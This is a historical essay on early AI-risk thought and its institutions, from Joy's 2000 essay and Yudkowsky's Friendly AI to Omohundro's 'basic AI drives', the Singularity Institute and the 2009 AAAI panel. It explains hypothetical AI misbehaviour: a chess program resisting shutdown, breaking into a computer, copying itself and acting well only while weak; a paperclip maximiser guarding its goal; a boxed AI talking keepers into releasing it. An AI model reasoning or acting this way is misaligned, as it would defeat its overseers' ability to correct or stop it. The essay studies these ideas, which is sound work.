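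Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had given up developing without waiting for other countries. An international ban followed in 1972. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify for technologies with so many commercial uses. Inspectors would need access to private laboratories and computer networks, companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would need something like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

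The precedent was weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspection system when Joy wrote, and talks to create one collapsed in 2001. If states could not police a ban on weapons with no commercial market, a ban on useful robots would be much harder to enforce.

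### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision for describing where technology was going and leaving out the society around it. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Instead, protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and arms treaties greatly slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable only a year earlier, but by 2000 consumers were boycotting them and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

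They also thought Joy skipped over the hardest steps. They said futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Simulations at Xerox, where Drexler had once worked with them, showed that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed plan for getting from a simulation to a working device. Robots could hardly learn, and computer scientists were about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old.

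This is a good reply to anyone who treats technology as an uncontrollable force, and the crop example is particularly strong because the public reacted before any disaster. The nuclear example is less reassuring. People turned against nuclear power partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they had time to react because each accident was limited. Joy feared an accident that would leave no time to respond. The description of robots was accurate for 2000, but Joy was writing about 2030.

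Brown and Duguid placed Joy in the tradition of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose gloomy predictions, they argued, failed partly because people heard the warnings and acted. They did not want him to keep quiet. In a later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that recognising the problems was vital, but warned that tunnel vision makes threats look larger and solutions smaller than they are.

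Technologists who shared Joy's expectations mostly objected to his remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The transhumanist Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored earlier work on the subject. Yudkowsky also opposed relinquishment, but by then he was worried that well-meaning programmers might give a very capable machine the wrong goal, a danger that neither Joy nor his critics had examined closely.

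### Why Yudkowsky stopped trying to hasten the singularity

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about superintelligence. As a teenager in 1996, he wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any problems beyond that were not for humans to solve. In autobiographical blog posts from 2008, he explained that he had believed there are facts about right and wrong, which a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. He had therefore expected any superintelligence to be good, and thought each day of delay meant deaths it could have prevented.

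Yudkowsky's doubts started with the technical question of what the machine would do if there were no moral facts that would move every possible mind. Around 2000 he began to work out how programmers might give an AI a morality, at first only as a precaution. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list that he had set aside time the previous September for a small paper on the subject, to accompany his much longer design for a superhuman AI. Eight months later the paper was more than twice as long as the rest of the design.

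The longer he worked on it, the less he believed that intelligence would produce good behaviour on its own. A machine can be very good at working out the consequences of its actions and still rank them by any standard its builders happened to give it. By his later account, he gave up the old view gradually and was slow to admit that his original plan could have killed everyone. He still wanted people to build superintelligence, but only after they knew how to make it friendly.

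### Machines without human motives

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a near-book-length document from the Singularity Institute, the small charity where Yudkowsky worked. It defines Friendly AI to cover every machine that can make plans in the real world, however capable it becomes, so a safeguard that works only while the machine is stupid or misinformed does not count.

Yudkowsky argued that most people pictured AI as a person, as in films where robots resent their masters and rebel. Resentment, selfishness and the urge to dominate are products of human evolution, and a machine would have no such instincts unless somebody put them there. This removes one reason for fear, but a machine without hatred would also lack sympathy, gratitude and the common sense that stops a person from carrying out an instruction in a monstrous way.

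He returned to this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. His example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist did not ask why a creature that evolved on another planet would find a human woman attractive. He found her attractive and treated this as a fact about her that the monster would notice too. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they assumed that any intelligent machine would see the point of being kind.

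The chapter also criticised inferring what a superintelligence will do from what it could do, which Yudkowsky called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but expecting a future full of them requires explaining why it would want to build them. The criticism applies to both optimists and pessimists. Moravec's robots drive up prices and Kurzweil's cure diseases, but both results depend on the goals their designers give them.

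### Why safety had to be in the design from the start

Yudkowsky thought that engineers and forecasters should be cautious in opposite directions. Someone planning a toll bridge should assume half as many drivers as expected when forecasting revenue, but ten times as many, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks, when designing the structure. A cautious forecaster would say that AI will improve slowly and need human help. A cautious designer should assume that it may go from roughly human intelligence to superintelligence in weeks or hours, rewrite its own code, hide its thoughts from its programmers, and acquire technology that makes switching it off impossible. On these assumptions, the programmers have to get it right the first time.

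For Yudkowsky this was more than a safety margin, because he thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome. He also had an argument for people who disagreed. Suppose a badly designed traffic-control AI endangers a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a superintelligence endangers everyone alive. With about six billion people in 2001, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second disaster means six million expected deaths, roughly as many as if the first were certain. Yudkowsky did not take the arithmetic literally, but he thought it showed that people should consider the stakes as well as the odds when choosing what to prepare for.

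He did not think a list of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would be enough, because nobody can foresee every situation. He divided the work into three problems: content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how the AI learns to make them), and structure (what makes it want to learn them). Ordinary AI research would solve much of the acquisition problem, since a machine too stupid to learn what people mean would not be very dangerous. Structure was the problem specific to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so the machine had to be built to welcome corrections and help find the errors.

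By 2008 Yudkowsky was describing the errors in more detail. He distinguished philosophical failure, in which programmers succeed in building the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which the machine does not do what they intended. He illustrated technical failure with a well-known story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all their test photographs correctly but failed in the Pentagon's trials. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. The story may be a legend, since nobody has traced the original project, but it shows how a system can pass its developers' tests without having learned what they intended.

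A superintelligence could make a similar mistake with much worse consequences. If its makers trained it on pictures of smiling people to teach it about happiness, it might fill the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. It would behave well while it was weak, because making real people smile would be the easiest way to get smiles.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could add friendliness to a finished AI. Neural networks are hard to inspect, and programs that evolve by random variation do not reliably keep the goal their designers intended. Researchers might spend decades perfecting such methods and then find that none could support a safe design. In their standard textbook, Russell and Norvig later wrote that Yudkowsky thought designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognising the limits of their own designs (quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*).

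### Bostrom's paperclip example

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known illustration of the concern. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. People would be in its way, and its goal would give their survival no value, even though it would bear them no grudge.

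The paperclip example assumes that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still pursue something people find pointless. Bostrom later named this assumption the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky had believed the opposite when he was younger. Paperclips make a useful example because nobody is afraid of them. If the story were about a machine built to win wars, readers would blame the goal, but here the danger comes from pursuing a harmless goal without limit.

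Bostrom accepted that such a machine might be confined to an isolated computer that could only exchange text with its keepers. He thought it might persuade them to release it, and cited "preliminary experimental evidence". The evidence was two role-playing sessions in which Yudkowsky played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who had promised to keep him confined. Both agreed to let him out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so how he persuaded them is unknown. The sessions are very little evidence about a superintelligence, though they do suggest that human keepers are a poor safeguard.

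Bostrom's solution was to give the machine a friendly top goal, which it would keep for the same reason that the paperclip maker keeps its goal. Someone who cares about you does not try to become a person who wants to hurt you, because given his current feelings, that would be a bad result. Bostrom saw this as a reason to build a superintelligence with one explicit top goal, unlike people, whose desires are so mixed that they may not have one.

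If the machine protects whatever goal it starts with, it will protect a slightly wrong goal as firmly as a right one. Bostrom's paper only partly resolves this problem. He mentioned the possibility of a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to its designers but has permanently lost something essential to human life. He suggested that people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really intended. But the machine would first have to care about their intentions, which is why Yudkowsky strongly emphasized building a machine that accepts correction.

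Bostrom argued that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it could end disease and poverty, and that if it was feasible at all, someone would probably build it sooner or later. He also thought it could protect people against advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn, but if a friendly superintelligence came first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology. Joy, who had considered the same technologies, wanted to slow all of them.

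### Omohundro's chess program

The paperclip example shows that one badly chosen goal could be disastrous. Omohundro, who had worked on machine learning, argued that almost any goal would lead to some of the same behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used "drive" to mean a tendency that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers deliberately counteract it. He presented the paper in March 2008 at a conference on general AI in Memphis, right after a talk on the ethics of military robots. The previous speaker had joked that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, published transcript).

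He started from a theorem in economics. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

*expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)*

According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising such a sum can be exploited. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Each trip takes him to a city he prefers, but after three trips he is back where he started and has paid three fares. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro expected that an AI able to redesign itself would look for all its weaknesses, and so come closer to perfect rationality than any person or animal.

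Suppose a program's only goal is to play as many good games of chess as it can. It plays 100 games a day and expects to run for another 1,000 days, for a total of 100,000 games. The figures are invented, but Omohundro's drives follow from comparing the totals the program would expect from different actions.

| Situation | Games if the program does nothing | Games if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. Preventing this takes a day. | 90,000 | 99,900 |
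| A second computer would double its speed. Breaking into one takes ten days. | 100,000 | 198,000 |
| Its programmers plan to make it spend half its time on draughts. Preventing this takes a day. | 50,000 | 99,900 |

The first row shows self-preservation. The machine would resist being switched off because it could then play no chess, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. It would resist even if the chance of being unplugged were only slightly above one in a thousand, because a day spent resisting would lose it only a thousandth of its games. The second row shows the acquisition of resources. Computers are one example, but space, time, matter, energy and money also help with almost any goal. The last row shows goal protection. The program judges the proposed change by its current goal, which would make half its future a waste.

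None of these sums includes the owner's wishes or the rights of the second computer's owner. Other people matter only if they affect the number of games. If the police would probably trace the break-in and destroy the program, the total for the second row would fall and the program would leave the second computer alone. It would then behave well because it was weak, and might stop doing so once it was strong enough to avoid being caught.

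Omohundro derived two further drives in the same way. The program would want to improve itself, because a better algorithm improves every later game. It would also want to copy itself onto other machines, because the copies would play more chess and protect against the loss of any one machine. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the original would still want to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the copies'.

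Designers might try to block these tendencies one at a time. They could hide the program's code from it, or give it a kind of revulsion against changing itself. Omohundro thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would treat each barrier as another problem to solve. For example, it could build a second program to do what it could not do itself.

He also discussed three cases in which a machine would not protect its goal. The goal might refer to itself, such as keeping the number stored as the goal at zero. A machine might be so short of memory that it deletes parts of its goal it never expects to need. Or, as Carl Shulman suggested, a machine might add revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals to deter attacks. Omohundro thought the first two cases unlikely in practice. Another problem arises if a chess program's goal is to increase a counter of its wins, because the easiest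 method is to change the number and stop playing. A goal about actual games avoids this problem.

Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to every chess program. Deep Blue searched through board positions, none of which represented the machine being switched off. A machine would develop the drives only if it could represent being switched off, had some means of preventing it, and pursued goals far enough ahead to make prevention worthwhile. Omohundro was describing systems that plan in the world at large, which nobody had built in 2008.

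Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that listeners often reacted angrily. Some stood up in his lectures, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that the drives applied only to evolved or emotional creatures. He had seen no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard, but simple proposals tended to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. He wanted a proper science of goal-driven systems and a matching engineering discipline.

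### The argument for starting early

The advocates gave four reasons why someone who accepted all this should not leave the problem to the people who would eventually build such machines.

Advocates of preparing began by arguing that a superintelligence might cure every disease or kill everyone, and that either result would affect all later generations. Bostrom saw no good reason to dismiss the possibility that it would arrive within the lifetime of people then alive, and thought even a small probability deserved serious attention. The argument does need the probability to be more than trivial, since otherwise almost any imaginable disaster would justify a research programme.

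The second reason was that people could not count on a chance to correct a mistake. Engineers usually learn from accidents, and Brown and Duguid give examples of societies doing the same. But a machine that protects its goal will resist repair, and if it has also become much more powerful than its makers, people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom concluded that trial and error would not work for dangers of this kind. This argument assumes that machines have the drives and gain power fairly quickly. If machines improved slowly and many groups had similar ones, people would have more opportunity to learn from small failures.

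The third reason was that nobody knew when the machines would arrive or how long the safety research would take. If superintelligence was forty years away and the research needed ten, people could safely wait for thirty, but if it was twenty-five years away and the research needed thirty, they were already late. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that experts may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and nine years later Enrico Fermi had a working reactor in Chicago. This is a reason not to rely on a warning, though one surprise in physics does not make AI imminent. Joy thought the atomic scientists' Pugwash conferences on arms control, which began in 1957, had started about fifteen years too late.

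Finally, hardly anyone was working on the problem. Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. An additional capable researcher could therefore make a large difference, whereas ordinary AI research already had thousands. Yudkowsky did not believe money could make up for a late start. If a foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to mention it without becoming interested in the problem. People who could make real progress would need years of training first.

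These reasons justify early work only if that work is useful, and many AI researchers thought it premature to design safeguards for a machine nobody knew how to build. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that both AI and the study of its safety were in chaos. But he thought anyone who declared progress impossible should say how long they had spent trying, and that being unready to solve the problem did not remove the need for a solution.

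## The organisations that promoted the subject

In 2000, no university had a research group on the dangers of superintelligence, and the subject's supporters mostly knew each other through email. By the end of 2012, they had a research charity, two conference series, and centres at Oxford and Cambridge. A few rich technology investors paid for much of this.

### From mailing lists to a charity

Many of the supporters met through the Extropy Institute, which Max More and another graduate student founded in the early 1990s to promote an optimistic, libertarian kind of transhumanism. They had no money, More recalled in a comment for Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress. Silicon Valley gave millions to the movement's offshoots only later. The institute's mailing list had more influence than the institute itself. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing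 list*, its members included Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI.

Drexler had also co-founded the Foresight Institute, in 1986, to prepare society for nanotechnology. This small charity promoted a technology nobody had built yet and tried to make it safe, much as Yudkowsky later tried to do for AI. People from the mailing lists could meet at its gatherings, and in May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his design for a superhuman AI in time for one.

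That February he had started a list of his own, SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how strange a future a person can discuss calmly. Members could therefore take superintelligence as their starting point and argue about what to do. One member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list died down after a couple of years, when the group moved to live chat. Everyone was still spread out at that point, by the same account.

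Yudkowsky had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' mailing list. On 27 July 2000 they and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was at first based in Atlanta. Yudkowsky was twenty and had never attended university.

### From building the machine to making it safe

Until 2006, the Singularity Institute wrote on its tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, now describes its original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says it turned its attention to AI risk between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky changed his mind, but some accounts date the change as late as 2005. Both dates make sense, because his views changed well before the institute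 gave up on building such an AI itself.

Later mission statements gradually moved away from that idea. In 2007 the aim was still to develop a safe general AI. The 2010 version added the aims of encouraging a research community and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. By 2013 the institute wanted to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, whoever created it, and would build such a machine itself only "as necessary".

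For its first few years the institute consisted mainly of Yudkowsky, whom it paid through research grants. It announced a programming language for AI, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. It appointed its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004 and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in donations over the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. In 2007 Thiel and two other donors together gave $323,000.

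The institute remained small. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles its tax filings, has detailed figures from 2010, shown in the table in thousands of dollars. Programme income came largely from its conference, the Singularity Summit.

| Year | Revenue | Donations | Programme income | Expenses | Salaries, including executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 159 | 645 | 201 |
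| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 956 | 321 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,314 | 428 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 702 | 301 |

The money spent on these salaries would have paid only a handful of people, who in 2011 worked from four apartments in downtown Berkeley. A few gifts could decide whether the institute survived. The Thiel Foundation gave $1,627,000 in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, nearly as much as the institute's total revenue for 2010 and 2011. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, gave almost exactly the same amount, though some of it came much later.

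In November 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, equal to about an eighth of its revenue the following year. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique explaining why he did not recommend the institute to donors. He questioned its central arguments, doubted that its activities served its goals, and saw little sign that its staff had the superior rationality they seemed to claim.

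Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director a few months earlier, accepted much of the criticism of how it worked and listed the changes he was making. He had already admitted in a public question-and-answer series that the field was speculative, that top researchers were hard to attract, and that there were no empirical milestones for measuring progress. Karnofsky later changed his mind about funding the institute. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he went on to lead, became its largest donor, giving $15.9 million.

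The institute took its new name in January 2013. Singularity University had just bought the Summit, and the institute had agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing it with the university. MIRI (2013) added that researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", so it chose a name as bland as those of university laboratories. It had also handed its training in reasoning skills to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, and intended to do only research. Without the Summit, its expenses fell by almost half.

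### The Summits and Singularity University

The first Singularity Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil and Hofstadter, who had debated the subject there six years earlier, both spoke. The other speakers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Thiel and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed much of what the others hoped for. Brooks spoke at the second Summit, and the institute began charging for tickets in 2008. The Summit took place every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York.

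David Wood, a British technologist, went to that year's Summit in San Jose and described it in *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008). Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, said that Moore's law would probably last until at least 2020. Dharmendra Modha of IBM said his laboratory had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of its real speed. He expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018, but nobody had done so by then. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT showed a robot that could allow for a person's mistaken beliefs. The science journalist John Horgan, invited to criticise, listed fields where progress had been flat, such as nuclear fusion and the treatment of mental illness. Kurzweil replied that only technologies that become information sciences grow exponentially, and that medicine was turning into one.

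Very little of the programme was about making AI safe. It mixed research, forecasts and advocacy, and a talk on an existing robot could make a prediction about superintelligence seem better founded than it was. But Wood left convinced that serious planners would soon have to discuss the singularity whether or not it happened, which was the effect the organisers wanted.

In October 2009 more than 800 people attended the New York Summit, where a weekend ticket cost $498. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes*, Myers (2009) described two hedge-fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the singularity mattered to their long-term investments. She also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had stayed away and said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. One student is weak evidence about a profession, but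 the contrast is plausible, since investors have reason to pay for early news of a remote possibility, while a student needs results within a few years.

Singularity University took Kurzweil's optimism further. He and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize competitions for inventors, founded it in 2008 and opened it the next year at a NASA research centre in California, with support from Google. It is not an accredited university. It ran a ten-week summer course for graduates and shorter, expensive ones for executives, and taught them to use rapidly improving technologies against problems such as disease and poverty. Superintelligence was a background topic, presented mostly as something to look forward to. The Singularity Institute was by then warning that superintelligence might kill everyone, so it had good reason to want a name that didn't suggest the same outlook.

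### People who wanted to build it and people who wanted to study the risk

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wanted to build general AI and thought the field needed its own scientific meeting. He, Pei Wang and others held the first conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in March 2008, and Omohundro presented his paper on AI drives there. The conference became annual and, unlike the Summit, had a call for papers, peer review and published proceedings.

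Goertzel was also the Singularity Institute's director of research. For about two years from 2008, the institute helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, and Google paid for eleven summer interns. At the San Jose Summit he described a series of applications, starting with teaching virtual dogs to dance and progressing to programs that would read scientific papers for their owners. In 2010, after he and the institute had parted, Goertzel publicly rejected its view that a general AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its designers could prove it friendly. He thought people would learn how to make such machines safe by building simple ones and studying them.

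Universities became involved through philosophy. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, within the philosophy faculty and a new school for long-term problems that the computing author James Martin had funded. The institute studied AI alongside other existential risks, human enhancement and how to reason about events that have never happened. Sandberg joined him there. They had no plans to build an AI and, unlike the Singularity Institute, could publish under a university's name.

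Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Its staff said the philosophy faculty had stopped them from raising funds or hiring since 2020 and then declined to renew their contracts. The university said it regularly reviews how it organises research, and acknowledged the institute's contribution to a new field. By then, other organisations had taken up much of its work.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge grew out of a conversation in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident with AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price had recently accepted a chair at Cambridge, and in 2012 they founded the centre with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. The founders treated AI as one of several dangers, including engineered diseases and extreme climate change. Tallinn supplied the first money,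 but the centre took a few years to raise enough to employ researchers.

These groups would have reacted very differently to a working design for a human-level machine. Most people at Goertzel's conferences would probably have wanted to see it published, and Singularity University would have found ways to use it. The Singularity Institute would have wanted it kept secret until someone could show it was safe. The Oxford and Cambridge groups would have studied what governments and laboratories should do. Because all of them used the word "singularity", outsiders could easily miss these differences.

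### Work that academics could assess

Much of the Singularity Institute's early writing appeared only on its own website, where no editor or referee had to approve it. Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) were an exception. The Summits also led to at least one academic debate. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York and turned his talk into a long article on the singularity for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later printed more than twenty responses.

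In November 2012 the institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. One result was a draft paper on how a logical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The participants cared about this because a machine that rewrites itself has to judge whether it can trust its successor's reasoning. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but it was much harder to judge whether real AI systems would ever work in a way that made the proofs useful.

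The most direct exchange with critics was *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 441-page volume that Springer published in 2013. Eden edited it with three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. They included short replies by other authors after many of the chapters and a separate section for sceptics.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that human-level AI might arrive within the century and soon set off an intelligence explosion. They recommended ways to make a controlled explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one. Hanson replied that their worry had little to do with AI. He argued that values differ more between generations when the world changes faster, so people would face a similar conflict with biological descendants. He accepted that the future may belong to minds with other values, but questioned whether AI makes this a new kind of problem.

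The forecaster Theodore Modis argued that a singularity could not happen because rapid growth in nature and technology always levels off. Dennis Bray, a cell biologist, argued that computers fell short of living brains. The collection's format made authors answer objections they might otherwise have ignored. The collection did not show what AI researchers as a whole thought, since the editors chose the contributors and most AI researchers read conference papers rather than philosophical collections.

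### The link to DeepMind

These networks also helped start DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had worked for Goertzel around 2000 and suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him for the title of a book. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize. At University College London he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and in 2010 the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

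Legg and Hassabis spoke at that year's Summit in San Francisco and used the trip to meet Thiel. His venture capital firm became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in January 2014, for about £400 million according to most reports, and agreed to set up an ethics board for its technology.

Legg said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but the Summit had still helped to fund faster progress towards general AI when nobody knew how to make it safe. This was a predictable drawback of publicity, because an audience persuaded that superintelligence is possible and enormously important will include people who want to build it.

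### What money, forums and outsider status did to the ideas

The main sociological study of this community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It examines online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that the same practices recruit members and produce the knowledge they rely on. A student might read a book about superintelligence, join a forum, take a job in AI on the forum's advice, and then help make safety research more influential. The study applies only partly to the period before 2014, because it mostly concerns the much larger field of recent years, which was funded in part by cryptocurrency fortunes.

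Yudkowsky started the website LessWrong in 2009 to teach clear reasoning and discuss AI. Many people in the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme first heard of the institute there, and at least four of its major donors in 2013 first came across it through his Harry Potter fan fiction. The institute's readers, researchers and funders had therefore often learned to think about AI from the same author, so they were poorly placed to notice any mistakes he had made early on.

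They did hear criticism, however. Karnofsky published his critique on LessWrong itself. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky for weeks in 2008 about how suddenly AI would take off, and the institute later published the debate as a book. But unlike a referee, these critics could not make the institute change a paper before it appeared.

An insider's comment in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* suggests that the emphasis on reasoning also helped to win support for the ideas. Engineers in Silicon Valley easily took transhumanist promises of immortality for a religion, but "rationalism" was presented in language they already respected. If this is right, the forum made the same claims about superintelligence more credible without adding any evidence for them.

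Private funding let people work on a question that ordinary grant committees would probably have rejected, but donors did not have to accept the institute's conclusions. Thiel had long favoured faster technological progress. In a 2025 lecture he said the Antichrist of this century would be an opponent of science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

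Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The institute's founders had little choice in 2000, however, because no university was studying the problem. Universities also face outside pressure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the journal issue that carried the sociological study complained that a few wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

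MIRI still regards its early isolation as a sign that it saw the problem before others did, and claims to have been the first organisation to work on it as a technical question. In its current description of itself, it concedes that its efforts failed and calls for all AI development to stop until somebody knows how to give a superintelligence goals compatible with human survival.

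## Why leading AI researchers were not alarmed

The organisations that promoted ideas about superintelligence worked mostly outside the AI profession, and for years the profession did not respond to them collectively. The closest it came was a study that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. He asked two dozen prominent researchers to consider where AI was heading, including whether people might lose control of it. Most of them were not alarmed, and they had better reasons than their short published report suggests.

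### The panel and its members

Horvitz felt that the society would eventually have to take a position. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he attributed this to "the rising voice of the technorati" and to people who were very concerned about intelligent machines. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was about to become a film, and some panel members thought that non-experts had begun to see the matter as urgent.

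AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that equal or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to respond to fears about loss of control, with Good's and Vinge's writings as the main examples, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines.

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Among the others were Tom Mitchell, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, Sebastian Thrun, who had built self-driving cars, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They divided into three subgroups:

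- pace, concerns, control and guidelines, under David McAllester;
- the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances, under Milind Tambe;
- ethical and legal challenges, under David Waltz.

After several months of discussion by email and phone, they met privately at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in February 2009. AAAI names 19 attendees and dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February, while the newspaper gives the date as 25 February.

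Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not on the panel. Wallach and Allen pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that it included no one from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions. Hofstadter had admitted inviting no serious skeptics to his Stanford debate nine years earlier. Horvitz's panel leaned toward skeptics, but it included at least one believer.

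McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that assessed the intelligence explosion, expected one himself, so the subgroup's scepticism can't have been unanimous. He told the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades. *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009) describes the two milestones McAllester expected. Computers would first become easy to talk to, starting with automated help systems that actually helped. Later a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same, in an "AI chain reaction". Fortnow disagreed, because he believed that people reason in ways no computer can.

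### The interim report of August 2009

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report summarising the panel's findings. The panel's members were enthusiastic about what AI could do for healthcare, transport, education and science. They had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and earlier attempts to give autonomous systems rules of behaviour like Asimov's. Most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

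They still wanted some of the same research as the advocates of preparation. Members agreed that it would be valuable to find better ways to understand and verify the range of a complex system's behavior, so that it would cause fewer surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more carefully and distinguish different kinds. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify the likelihood and risks of each kind.

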